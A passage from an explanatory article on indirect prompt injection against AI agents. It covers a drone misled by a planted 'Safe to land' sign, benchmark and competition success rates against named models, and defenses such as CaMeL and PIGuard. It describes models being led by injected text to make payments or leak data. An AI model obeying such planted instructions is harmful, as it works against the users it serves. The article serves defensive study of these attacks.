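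Most of these are component-level results, since the researchers counted the model's answers to still images. Even the robot-car figures come from photographs taken by the car's camera, not from collisions. The system-level evidence comes from one simulated scene, in which a drone had to choose between landing on a clear roof and landing on one covered in debris. Without a sign, it always landed on the clear roof. A sign reading "Safe to land" on the debris-covered roof diverted it in 92% of flights. Nobody has shown that the same signs work on newer models or commercial vehicles.

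CaMeL would be hard to apply here because a vehicle sometimes has to obey a sign it has never seen, such as one held up by a road worker. Burbano and colleagues point out that the vehicle can't ask every stranger on the street for proof of identity. A maker can still require that no text override the brakes. If a separate distance sensor stops the robot car in front of any obstacle, a sign can't make it hit the vehicle ahead, though it may still send the car the wrong way.

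### Better training or limits outside the model?

Some developers may hope that training will make models resistant enough to do without these restrictions. The best 2026 evidence for this is in the table. Without CaMeL, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks, while more than a third succeeded against the older GPT-4.1. The earlier finding that recent Gemini and some Claude models resisted over 99% of attacks reused from a competition is further evidence. Training also matters to the clinic because a model that ignores hidden text will write a correct summary, which permissions can't ensure.

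But AgentDojo's standard attacks are fixed, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating GPT-5.5's result as immunity. People who can adapt their attacks do better. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Every model failed at least some of the time, with attack success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though attackers usually had to hide the harmful action from the user as well. Successes kept coming at a roughly constant rate throughout the competition, so the attackers weren't running out of ideas.

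Whether 0.5% is acceptable depends on the application. If a criminal emails a false bill to 100,000 of the bank's customers and the assistant obeys it 0.5% of the time, 500 customers lose money. The real figure could be lower, because competitors could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action they had to make it take. It could also be higher, because a criminal would send only his best attack, whereas the 0.5% includes every failed attempt.

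Limits outside the model can stop an attack without recognising it. With CaMeL, a system that sets such limits, applied within and between the agents, the attack success rate was zero for all five models in the table, including the two that were easy to attack without it. Filters that look for suspicious text are more fragile. Ma and colleagues tested one called PIGuard, which stopped every standard attack on GPT-4o-mini but let 28% through once the attacker adapted. They argue that rewording an attack can't defeat CaMeL if its policies are correct, because CaMeL tracks where data came from, not how it is phrased.

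That guarantee depends on the interpreter and the policies being correct, and it failed between agents until researchers fixed the problem. It may also be harder to provide for an agent that works by looking at a screen and clicking. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) extends CaMeL to such agents, but some attacks still succeeded, and the agent used 1.88 times as many tokens.

Still, for harms that require a particular action, the evidence favours limits enforced outside the model. The bank should require that no injected text can redirect a payment, even if the model follows every instruction in its input, and should test this by replacing the model with a program written to request forbidden payments. The requirement also still applies if the developer changes the model, possibly at a time that doesn't suit the bank.

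The clinic can use the same approach to prevent leaks, but it can't write a policy that detects a misleading summary. It has to rely partly on the model's training for that, so it should test each new version of the model with altered letters and keep the allergy list outside the model's control.
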